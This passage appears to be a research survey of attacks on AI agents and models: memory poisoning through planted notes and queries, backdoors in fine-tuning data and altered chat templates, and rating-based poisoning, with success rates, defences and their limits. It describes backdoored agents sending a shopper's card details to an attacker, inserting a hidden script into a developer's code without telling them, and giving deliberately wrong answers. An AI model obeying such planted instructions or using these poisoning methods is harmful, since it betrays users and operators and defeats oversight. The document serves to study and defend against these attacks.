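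A low success rate for the whole attack can also hide a weakness at one step. In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the notes meant to change an agent's actions. For related requests, the memory system retrieved 94% of such notes, and the model acted on 60% of those in its context. Multiplying the three rates gives

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.037$$

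Most of the model's protection is at the step where it writes to its memory, so an attacker who found another way to write there would succeed far more often. A tester who measured only the final action would find a success rate of about 4% and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores planted notes.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on the public websites of commercial assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so these are not general success rates, but they confirm that the writing step can succeed in real products.

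### Six defences at different positions

Leong then compared six defences in 5,040 runs. Each of nine open-weight models completed 40 runs with the attack and 40 without it under each of seven conditions (the six defences and no defence). All nine models had stored and followed the planted rule in earlier screening, and they stored it again in every attacked run, so the test measures only whether a defence stops the agent from acting on it.

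| Defence | What it does | Attack success, nine models | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Minimiser | removes irrelevant parts of the user's message | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sanitiser | looks for known injection patterns in the user's message | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG Sanitiser | looks for the same patterns in retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| RAG LLM Judge | has a small model label each retrieved document | 88.9% | 100% |
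| Prompt Hardening | adds four security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Memory Sandbox | removes the tool that reads stored notes | 11.1% | 0% |

The last column leaves out QwQ-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, whose results changed when Leong repeated the tests. The apparent benefit of Prompt Hardening came entirely from Qwen3.5-122B.

The first two defences failed because they checked only the user's message, which was an ordinary request. The memo arrived later through the document search, so even a perfect filter on the user's message would have missed it.

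The next two did process the memo, so their position does not explain why they failed. The RAG Sanitiser used a classifier built from only 60 examples, and the judge was a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither ever flagged the memo, nor did a judge with 7 billion parameters. When Leong showed the memo to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms on ten harmless documents. A stronger judge at the same position might therefore work, but nobody has tested one inside a running agent.

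One rule in Prompt Hardening directly banned email to any address the user had not given in the current session, but the seven models sent the email anyway. The result depends on the model, however. In a separate experiment, a similar rule stopped GPT-5.1 in all 50 runs and GPT-4.1-mini in none.

Memory Sandbox cuts the connection between the stored note and the later action, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. But it left the original memo in the company's documents, where some models found it again. In tests through Amazon's cloud service, Mistral Large 3 sent the email in 39 of 40 runs despite the sandbox, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. Mistral Large 3 could still list the names of its notes, and it searched the documents for the missing rule. In most of the runs where the attack succeeded on gpt-oss-120b, the model reread the memo during an unrelated task and sent the email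 before the final session began.

GPT-5.1 did something similar in another experiment. Without the tool for reading notes, it sent the email in 74 of 99 runs, and in all 74 it had searched the documents first. When Leong also removed the document search, it sent the email in none of 285 runs. To stop a planted rule, a defence has to cover every tool that can return the rule's text. Deleting a malicious note may achieve little while the document that produced it is still available.

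### Limits of the experiment

Several features of the set-up helped the attacker. The tools were simulated, and the one for saving drafts included a reminder to send them. The user explicitly asked the agent to save any rules it found. The collection held only three documents: the memo, a second planted file with the same address, and a confidential project document. Nearly every search in the defence test returned all three, so the agent was almost certain to see the memo. In a real company, a planted memo would compete with thousands of other files.

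The documents also remained available between the first session and the last. Agents searched them again during the unrelated tasks in 1,480 of the 2,520 attacked runs, so for some models the stored note may not have been the only reason the attack persisted. Leong also used a single payload in one main wording. The success rates are useful for comparing models and defences, but they don't predict how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

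An earlier version of the study concluded that commercial models often store planted rules but rarely act on them. A software bug had distorted that version. The program saved only the name of each rule, not its text, so agents had nothing to follow when they read their notes. GPT-5.1 sent the email in 10 of 10 runs after the bug was fixed and in 0 of 10 when Leong put it back on the same day. Leong withdrew the conclusion and retested all 29 endpoints in October 2026. The rate of 74 in 99 for GPT-5.1 predates the fix, so the exact rate is uncertain.

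### Longer delays

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker less help. The attacker sends one email, and the user never asks the assistant to save rules. The assistant reads the email while checking the inbox and stores part of it. When the user later mentions a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker.

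After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on how the assistant's memory worked, and in 15–85% with GPT-5-mini. Success varied a lot with the order of the sessions but did not decline steadily as their number grew. With one type of memory, the attack always succeeded for 14 of 20 reorderings of the same history and succeeded much less often for the other six.

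This attacker needs very little write access but must know a lot about the assistant. In each of up to 40 rounds, a program wrote eight versions of the email, tried them on a copy of the assistant and improved the best ones. To build that copy, the attacker has to know the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. Das and colleagues then sent the emails they had developed for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, to the larger GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one type of memory and from 85% to zero with another.

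One of their defences tracks where text came from instead of judging whether it is malicious. A session becomes "tainted" when the assistant reads email or retrieves a tainted note. Any note written in a tainted session is also tainted, and a tainted session cannot send anything. A note based on the attacker's email is therefore tainted, and any later session that retrieves it cannot send anything either. Das and colleagues prove that this blocks the attack as long as the software tracks the labels completely, and the attack's measured success rate was 0%. However, the assistant can no longer read an email and then reply to it without the user's intervention.

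*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied how planted text can survive in an agent's memory when that memory keeps only the most recent material. The text was on a web page and told the agent to revisit the page before each action, which put a new copy into memory every time. It stayed there throughout the 20 or so tasks that followed, while ordinary injections disappeared. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, and about 15% of the time or less when it stored only a summary of lessons from that history.

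Yang and colleagues describe the danger of a single exposure, but their agents first did three tasks designed to lead them to the malicious page, or 300 when the memory was a searchable store. The malicious text also told the agent to carry out the payload in every task. The effect persisted but was not dormant, so it was closer to continuous remote control than to a backdoor.

### Poisoned training combined with a planted document

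Developers have responded to indirect injection by training models to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, showed that an attacker can get around this training by also poisoning the model's fine-tuning data. The behaviour they wanted from the model *M* amounts to this rule:

$$M(s, d) = \begin{cases} \text{answer to } a & \text{when } d \text{ contains } t\,a\,t \\ \text{answer to } s & \text{when it does not} \end{cases}$$

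Here *s* is the user's instruction, *d* is the document, *t* is the trigger, and *a* is the attacker's instruction, placed in the document between two copies of the trigger. The poisoned examples contained only harmless instructions, but they taught the model to obey any instruction between two copies of the trigger. The attacker could therefore choose the payload later and write it on a web page.

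Chen and colleagues poisoned 2% of 100,000 examples and fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then applied two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ trains a model to answer the user's real request when the input also contains an injected instruction. SecAlign also gives the model the answer to the injected instruction as an example of what to avoid. In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to pass on a phishing message. The table compares the backdoor with the most successful of five ordinary injection methods.

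| Model | StruQ, ordinary injection | StruQ, backdoor | SecAlign, ordinary injection | SecAlign, backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.2% | 100% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.0% | 96.4% | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.2% |

SecAlign stopped almost every ordinary injection but almost none of the backdoored ones, probably because the defensive examples did not contain the trigger and so did not conflict with the rule the model had learned from the poisoned examples.

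This attacker must first get about 2,000 examples into someone's fine-tuning data, then place the trigger and an instruction where the model will read them. That requires more access than either attack alone, but outsiders can sometimes do both, for instance by uploading a dataset and publishing a web page. If defences against ordinary injections keep improving, access to training data may become more valuable to attackers.

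## Experiments with altered chat templates

An instruction planted in a document competes with instructions from the operator and the user. The chat template adds the markers that the model uses to distinguish these sources. Someone who rewrites the template can therefore add an instruction that appears to come from the operator.

### What a template does on every request

According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens. The application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some text. On every request, the chat template turns the whole list into one sequence, with special tokens that mark the roles. The sequence usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without one the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

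Even two models fine-tuned from the same base can need different markers, and the wrong markers make a model perform much worse, so a template usually ships with its model. Many templates also have to describe tools to the model or handle its written reasoning. Developers therefore write templates in Jinja, a small programming language that can search text.

Developers train chat models to treat text under the system marker as directions on how to behave. The model receives only the finished sequence, which does not show whether the operator or the template supplied a particular sentence. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same malicious instruction under the system marker and under the user marker to measure how much the marker matters. With Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded more often under the system marker in all five text-classification tasks they tried.

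Defenders can alter chat templates too. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that wrap the user's message in a warning that it is untrusted. Combined with a safety-minded system prompt, these templates raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts by about 12 percentage points on average across seven models. This defense protects against hostile users but doesn't help if the template itself is malicious.

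### Where the condition is written

In the attack by Fogel and colleagues, the template itself checks for the trigger. If *F* is the original template, *F′* the altered one and *m* the conversation, the rule is

$$F'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi \text{ followed by } F(m) & \text{if } m_u \text{ contains } \tau \\ F(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *m<sub>u</sub>* is the latest user message, τ is the trigger phrase and π is the hidden instruction. If *m<sub>u</sub>* contains τ, regardless of capitalization, the template puts π at the start of the system text, before anything the operator wrote. Otherwise, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original. One template can contain several such rules, each with its own trigger and instruction.

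Wang and colleagues put the condition in the instruction instead. Their template adds the same sentence to the end of the operator's system prompt on every request, which in the same notation is

$$F'(m) = F(m + I_b) \quad \text{for every } m$$

where *I<sub>b</sub>* tells the model to give a certain label to any text that contains the trigger. The template doesn't check anything, so the model has to notice the trigger and apply the rule. This is the instruction backdoor that some of the same researchers had earlier put into customised assistants, with a different way of delivering it.

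This makes a large difference to dormancy. In Fogel and colleagues' version, a request without the trigger gives the model the same input as a clean template would, so the backdoor stays dormant regardless of how the model behaves. In Wang and colleagues' version, the model reads the malicious instruction every time and can misapply it. On messages without the trigger word, Mistral-Small's accuracy at classifying text messages as spam or legitimate fell from 77.3% to 51.8%. Half the messages were spam, so a model that gave every message the same label would score 50%. The attack success rate was 99.8%, which suggests the model was giving the attacker's label to nearly everything.

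In most other cases ordinary accuracy changed little. In a few it rose, for example from 82.5% to 90.3% for Yi-34B on the same messages. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on clean text tended to improve when they lengthened the trigger by repeating it. They suspect that the short version resembled parts of ordinary words and sometimes set off the rule by accident.

When the model does the check, the attack's success also depends on the model's ability. The table gives the attack success rate when the trigger is a single word.

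| Model | Film reviews (2 labels) | News (4 labels) | Products (6 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 95.3% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 76.5% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 100% | 49.4% | 16.6% |
| Yi-34B | 99.6% | 78.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 100% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
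| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues used the last three models as online services, so they could not change the template and typed the instruction into the system prompt instead. These results are therefore further evidence about altered system prompts. They still suggest that the smaller models gave unreliable results because of their limited ability to follow the rule, and that newer open-weight models would follow it more often.

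### Wrong answers and planted links in eighteen models

Fogel and colleagues tested their version on eighteen open-weight models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared a clean template and an altered one, each with and without the trigger. In the first experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers.

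With a clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. The trigger alone and the altered template alone made little difference. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

The wrong answers were fluent, but not always subtle. One model said that Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when he wanted him to become a priest, an error few readers would catch. But Llama-3.1-8B also named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. The accuracy score counts every wrong answer alike, so it doesn't measure how many would deceive a user.

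In the second experiment, the trigger was a request for references, and the hidden instruction told the model to include the attacker's link. The link was either visible, hidden in a comment that a web browser would not display, or encoded as a string of letters and digits. Fogel and colleagues tested each of the first two forms with 200 questions and the encoded form with 100. No model produced the link in any form unless the template was altered and the trigger was present. The table shows some of the results.

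| Model | Correct answers, clean | Correct answers, triggered | Visible link | Hidden link | Encoded link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% | 70% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| Mistral-8B | 88.4% | 29.2% | 95% | 75% | 60% |
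| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

Larger models in the same family usually followed the instruction to give wrong answers more reliably. With the trigger present, accuracy in the Llama family fell from 19.2% in the smallest model to 0.2% in the largest, and the Qwen2.5 and Gemma models showed the same pattern. Fogel and colleagues conclude that better instruction-following makes a model easier to exploit, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. The encoded links did not fit this pattern, as Llama-3.2-1B produced them in 80% of trials and the larger Llama-3.1-8B in none.

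### Agents

The same hidden instruction can do more harm in an agent, because an agent acts on what it reads. Fogel and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, and the benchmark measures separately whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were met. Agent Security Bench gives each agent legitimate tools and one malicious tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses the malicious one. The researchers added the trigger, a request to do the task carefully, to the end of the user's instructions.

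| Model | AgentDojo, altered template and trigger | Security Bench, clean template | Security Bench, altered template, no trigger | Security Bench, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in at most 0.8% of runs without the trigger. On Agent Security Bench, two of the models sometimes chose the malicious tool even without the trigger. The backdoor therefore raised the rate of choosing that tool by about 80 percentage points for Mistral-8B, but by only 18 for GPT-OSS-20B and 9 for Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues describe the attack as reliable across both benchmarks. The backdoor did reliably stay dormant without the trigger, but the attack succeeded reliably only on some models.

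Fogel and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate on Qwen3-8B in AgentDojo to the long reasoning the model writes before it acts. In about 46% of the failed attacks, its reasoning covered only the user's task and never returned to the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. Because the model rarely refused, they consider the result an accident of how it works, not a safety feature.

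That explanation accounts for only part of the gap. If every run that failed through lack of tokens or a wrong number had succeeded instead, the rate would have been

$$0.192 + 0.808 \times (0.28 + 0.15) \approx 0.54$$

which is still below the other two models. Losing track of a hidden instruction also protects the user, whatever the reason. But the comparison between models is not a fair one. Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B received an instruction with the details of the malicious action already filled in, while Qwen3-8B had to work them out. Fogel and colleagues expect that the same help would close much of the gap, but they did not test this.

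Users could also notice the attack's effects. With the trigger, Mistral-8B's completion rate for the user's own AgentDojo tasks fell from 31.7% to 15.7%, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 51.1% to 34.0%. But both models failed so often without the trigger that a user might not suspect an attack.

The benchmarks' own defences against prompt injection made little difference. One AgentDojo defence puts clear boundaries around text from emails and web pages so that the model treats it as data. It had no measurable effect, because the hidden instruction was in the system text. On Agent Security Bench, two similar defences left Mistral-8B's rate at 79% and 82%. A third, which adds warnings to the prompt, cut it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. Like the filters in Leong's experiments that checked only the user's message, these defences failed because the attack came through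 a part of the input they did not guard.

### Two demonstrations

Fogel and colleagues also attacked two real agent programs, in a handful of trials each. The first, browser-use, operates a web browser and ran on the model Qwen3-14B. The trigger was the wording of a payment form, which appears on its own when a customer reaches an online shop's checkout. They tested it with a fake shop and card. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, addresses and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials where the task was only to research a product.

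The second was OpenHands, a platform for programming agents, running on CodeScout-14B. The trigger was a developer's request to get a web application ready for production. In five trials with this request, the agent made the usual improvements and added a line that loaded the attacker's script into the finished page, without mentioning the line to the developer. When someone opened the page, the script stole login data, including a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment. In five trials without the request, the agent did not add the line.

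These trials show that an attack through an altered template can cause real damage, but they are too few to estimate how often it succeeds. Four successes in four trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 50%, and five in five with about 57%.

The shopping test also skipped the step of loading the altered template from the downloaded model. In the researchers' instructions for repeating the test, the server instead loads the template from a separate file, through a setting that the operator controls. The file's name suggests that this template also switches off written reasoning, the stage at which Qwen3-8B often lost track of the hidden instruction.

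### Whether the software uses the bundled template

An altered template has no effect unless the victim's software applies it. Fogel and colleagues tested three models in four common programs for running models (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) and got similar results in all four. Accuracy with the trigger present never rose above 10%. They conclude that choosing a different program offers no protection, because every program applies the template before the model starts.

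This holds only if each program takes the template from the downloaded file, and programs differ in whether they do so by default. According to the llama.cpp manual that Debian distributes, the llama.cpp server uses the template in the model file unless the operator chooses another, so an altered template would take effect there by default.

Ollama may not use the template in the model file. According to Hugging Face's guide to running its models in Ollama, the system picks a template from a list of common ones, based on the one in the file. A custom template has to be written in Go rather than Jinja. In the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user found that a Gemma 4 model ran with a short generic template although the downloaded file contained the full one. This fault would probably also have removed a backdoor in the original template. However, according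 to the guide, the owner of a repository can add a system prompt in a separate file. An attacker could put an instruction like Wang and colleagues' there, but anyone who opened the file would see it.

vLLM's documentation recommends loading the tokenizer from the original model and not from the GGUF file, because converting the bundled one is slow and prone to errors. The template normally comes with the tokenizer, so an operator who follows this advice may avoid an altered template without knowing it.

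Fogel (2025) drew a similar distinction in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, the first public account of the attack. Models that work with a standard template are a lower risk, because users tend to rely on the one built into their software. Models that call tools, reason or process images often need their own template, which users expect to look complicated.

### Defences

#### Comparison with the publisher's template

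A template is readable text, so a user can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. An added condition shows up as extra lines, even if the attacker has partly disguised it.

Users have to check the template in the file they download, because the model's web page may show a different one. Fogel found that Hugging Face's page for a model displays the template from only the first GGUF file in the repository. An attacker can put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the compressed version that most people download. The online tool *Chat Template Editor* carries a warning about the same limitation.

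The other difficulty is false alarms, because companies often change templates for good reasons, such as to add their own system prompt. Fogel and colleagues think this makes the comparison impractical on a large scale. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson compared displayed and embedded templates across Hugging Face. The mismatches he found were differences of style or structure, often because someone had adapted the model for other software. He considers a mismatch a reason for closer inspection, but not evidence of an attack.

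This objection matters more for a platform than for a single operator, because a platform has to decide which of many altered templates are malicious. An operator can avoid that decision by loading the publisher's template instead of the bundled one, as long as it is compatible with the software and the model version.

#### Scanning for suspicious patterns

Fogel and colleagues propose that platforms scan templates for a combination of features: a loop over the messages, a check for a particular phrase in the user's text, and an insertion into the system text. The scan would also look for web addresses, orders, and demands for secrecy. It would have flagged both altered files in their agent demonstrations, but this is weak evidence that it works, because they designed the rules with those files in mind and did not measure false alarms.

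They also explain how an attacker could get past it, for instance by encoding the trigger phrase or by spreading the check over several parts of the template. The attack by Wang and colleagues would get past the main rule without any disguise, because its template never checks the user's text.

That attack has a different weakness, because its instruction appears in every prompt. According to *What Is the Right Way to Configure GGUF Models?*, llama.cpp's server can display the exact text that the template produces. An operator who checked any request this way would see the planted sentence. With Fogel and colleagues' template, the operator would see the planted instruction only in a request that contained the trigger.

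Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether templates contained harmful instructions. It saw 40 altered templates five times each and flagged them in only 15 of the 200 cases. It flagged no clean templates. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do better. But an instruction to label certain texts as "positive" can look like an ordinary part of the operator's task, and a judge that does not know the operator's intentions has little basis for flagging it.

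#### Sandboxing

In 2024 a security researcher found that a malicious template could run arbitrary code on a user's machine through llama-cpp-python, a popular way of running GGUF files. The developers fixed this by sandboxing templates, which restricts what their code can do. Sandboxing does not stop these backdoors, because they only add text to a prompt, which every template must be able to do.

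### What the attacker saves

Fogel and colleagues write that with their attack "no traditional access requirement remains". The attack is a real advance over one on the system prompt, because the attacker can put an instruction in the same privileged position without breaking into the operator's software or hosting the assistant.

The attack has no such advantage over altered weights, since both need only an account on a site where people download models.

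Altering the template instead of the weights mainly saves the attacker effort. A few lines of template text, adapted to each model family's format, worked to some degree in all 18 models that Fogel and colleagues tried, whereas Tanveer's weight edits never produced the complete payload in seven of 18 models. The attacker doesn't need a graphics card, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. Compression disabled the edited weights in Tanveer's tests, but it doesn't change the template.

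A backdoor in a chat template also has no effect until its trigger appears, whereas trained backdoors usually change the model's behavior somewhat even without the trigger. Testing the model on ordinary questions therefore won't reveal the altered template, and neither will checking the weights, which are genuine.

In return, the attacker leaves the whole attack in readable text, where anyone who opens the template can find and replace it. The attack also works only if the victim's software uses the altered template, a small extra requirement that the older attack on the weights does not have.

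The attack also depends on the trigger appearing. In the main experiments, Fogel and colleagues themselves added the trigger phrase to the prompts. They chose everyday phrases so that users would supply them without help, but did not measure how often real users write them. A shopping agent will certainly encounter a payment form eventually, but it is less certain that a user who wants a fact will ask for it in the attacker's exact words, and a check for an exact phrase will miss every paraphrase.

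Altering a template might take less access than altering weights in one situation, when the attacker proposes the change to the owner of an existing repository. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can distribute an altered tokenizer without a model. *Chat Template Editor* lets people with access to a repository propose a changed template to its owner, although not for GGUF files. A maintainer who would never accept new weights from a stranger might accept a few lines that seem to fix a problem with tool calls. The attacker would then reach everyone who already trusts that repository, without publishing a model. None of these experiments tested whether maintainers would notice a malicious change.

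## Experiments with no more access than an ordinary user has

An attacker who alters a chat template still has to get a file onto other people's machines. An ordinary chatbot user can usually affect the chatbot only by sending messages and rating the replies. Researchers have tested whether either is enough to change how the chatbot behaves for other users.

### Ratings

Some providers train on users' ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a reply may put the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out of training.

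A rating alone gives an attacker little control, because the model writes the reply. Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator had the same difficulty. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, solved this by dictating the possible replies in the prompt. The attacker asks the model to toss a coin and to give a true statement for one result and a false one for the other. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it comes up. One false statement was that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle.

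The prompt aims for even odds because the user can't upvote a reply that never appears, and training changes little if the model already gives that reply every time. A simplified calculation makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability of the false reply and *z* its log-odds, so that *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The user gets to upvote the false reply in a share *p* of attempts, and each upvote pushes *z* up in proportion to the slope of log *p*:

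$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p, \qquad \text{average push per attempt} \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)$$

The product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. An even coin therefore has about 25 times as much effect per message as a very lopsided one. If the user also downvotes the true reply, the effect doubles, but the best odds stay the same.

Real models came fairly close to even odds of giving the attacker's reply. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 47%. Zephyr-7B, an older model that Hillel and colleagues used for their main experiments, included it in 68% of replies, sometimes along with other text.

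#### What privileged access achieved

Hillel and colleagues first measured the most that this kind of training could teach a model, using access that no ordinary user has. They added plain questions with false answers directly to the training set and marked those answers as good. Of the 2,000 examples in the set, 10% were poisoned. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open questions. The attack by an ordinary user fell far short of these figures on open questions about facts.

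#### What an ordinary user achieved

The next experiments kept the 10% share but used only the coin-toss prompts.

| What the attacker wanted | Multiple choice (two options) | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in invented animals | from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with the target question added to the prompt | no clear effect |
| False financial news | from 34% to 80.7% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

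Guessing between two options would give a rate of about 50%, so 51% or 53% may mean only that the model no longer favored either one. The 65% and 80.7% are better evidence that it had learned the falsehood. But people rarely offer a chatbot two options, and when the researchers asked what a wag was without offering any, the model answered from what it had learned before the poisoning. It did so even when as many as 2,000 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers.

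More worryingly, the model learned to disable the check that a server is genuine when writing code to fetch data from a cryptocurrency exchange. Hillel and colleagues suspect that this worked because the model could already write the code both ways, so training only had to make the unsafe version more likely, whereas teaching a false fact means overriding what the model has already learned. The exchange's address could serve as a trigger that users supply themselves. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the flaw stays dormant without the trigger, because the test can't detect whether it also appears in code for other sites.

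The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single replies marked good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, Hillel and colleagues report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones, although they call the two methods comparable.

#### What a provider might change

The simulation used a script to assign the ratings and a public dataset in place of the other users, and it trained only a small LoRA adapter added to the model. At a large provider, one person's 200 ratings might be mixed with 20 million others, making up 0.001% of the total instead of the simulation's 10%.

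Dilution may protect the provider less than this suggests. On the multiple-choice questions about financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still produced a rate of 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as it did for Souly and colleagues. But that share of poisoned examples is a thousand times the share in the example above. A provider may also turn ratings into a general reward signal, as OpenAI did, instead of training directly on each upvoted reply. The attacker would then have to shift that signal first, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the share of poisoned ratings matters more there.

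Filtering would probably help too, because a prompt that dictates its own reply is easy to recognise. A provider could discard such conversations or limit how many ratings it accepts from one account. An attacker could respond by using more accounts and varying the wording, which made little difference to the results in the simulation. Nobody has tested the attack against these measures.

Large numbers of user ratings can change a model in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI thinks the user-rating signal it added in April 2025 may have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. But the sycophancy resulted from many users' ratings combined with several other changes, so it is not evidence that one dishonest user could have the same effect.

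### Messages that an agent remembers

Attacking an agent with persistent memory is faster, because the attacker does not have to wait for anyone to train a model. Some agents save each request together with the reasoning that answered it. When a new request arrives, the agent finds the most similar old ones and adds them to its context as worked examples. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted false examples in this memory with an attack called MINJA.

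An attacker who wants a hospital's agent to confuse patient A with patient B can ask an ordinary question about A and add a claim that A's data is now stored under B. The agent accepts this, looks up B, and saves the request with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question several times, shortening the claim a little each time, and does the same with other questions about A. The agent keeps making the switch because its memory now contains examples of it. Eventually it saves an ordinary-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that starts by switching to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the patient number in the question acts as the trigger. The software retrieves the saved record, and the agent copies the mistake.

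Dong and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of agent, with nine pairs of terms to swap in each row of this table. They used 10 or 15 attack questions per pair and shortened the claim four or five times for each. They mixed these questions with 30 to 50 harmless ones from other users.

| Task | Model | False records stored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, one patient swapped for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
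| Hospital records, one drug swapped for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, one product swapped for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, one product swapped for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions, answer changed | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Exam questions, answer changed | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for storing and 76.8% for the attack. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than two percentage points on average in the hospital and shopping tasks, but by 10 points on the exam questions.

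The attack questions are hard to filter because they look like ordinary work. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for one patient's data being moved to another, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions in one hospital task. With the same instruction, it caught none of the 135 in the shopping task. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping questions, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in the hospital task. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes a better-disguised attack that combines several remembered experiences, each harmless by itself.

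#### Fuller memories and memories that rewrite

The agents in these experiments started with memories that were empty or held only four records. In the patient-swapping task, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100. The rate changed much less in the drug and shopping tasks.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a steeper drop. They put six genuine records into a hospital agent's memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o mini and from 53% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. It rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the attacker sent four messages instead of two and the software retrieved ten records per question instead of three. The study was small,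 with a single pair of patients, and its software compared questions letter by letter, not by meaning, which favours genuine records that contain the same patient number. Still, it shows that a success rate measured on a nearly empty memory can greatly overstate the rate against an agent already in use.

Many newer memory systems pick out facts that seem important and rewrite them instead of saving whole exchanges. This can break up the chain of reasoning that MINJA needs. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried MINJA on three such systems, and it succeeded in only 1% to 26% of trials.

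Their own attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on the same systems, with one message. It uses a trigger that looks like the name of a person or place, since rewriting tends to leave names unchanged. The message also includes a sentence that links the trigger to the payload so that the software stores them together. A program searches for a trigger that makes any text containing it more similar to the stored note than to the other 2,000 or so notes in memory. The attacker can run this search on a freely available model, without knowing which one the victim's software uses. However, the victim's later request has to contain this odd name. The attacker could hide the name in a document that the victim asks the agent to read, but would then have to act a second time.

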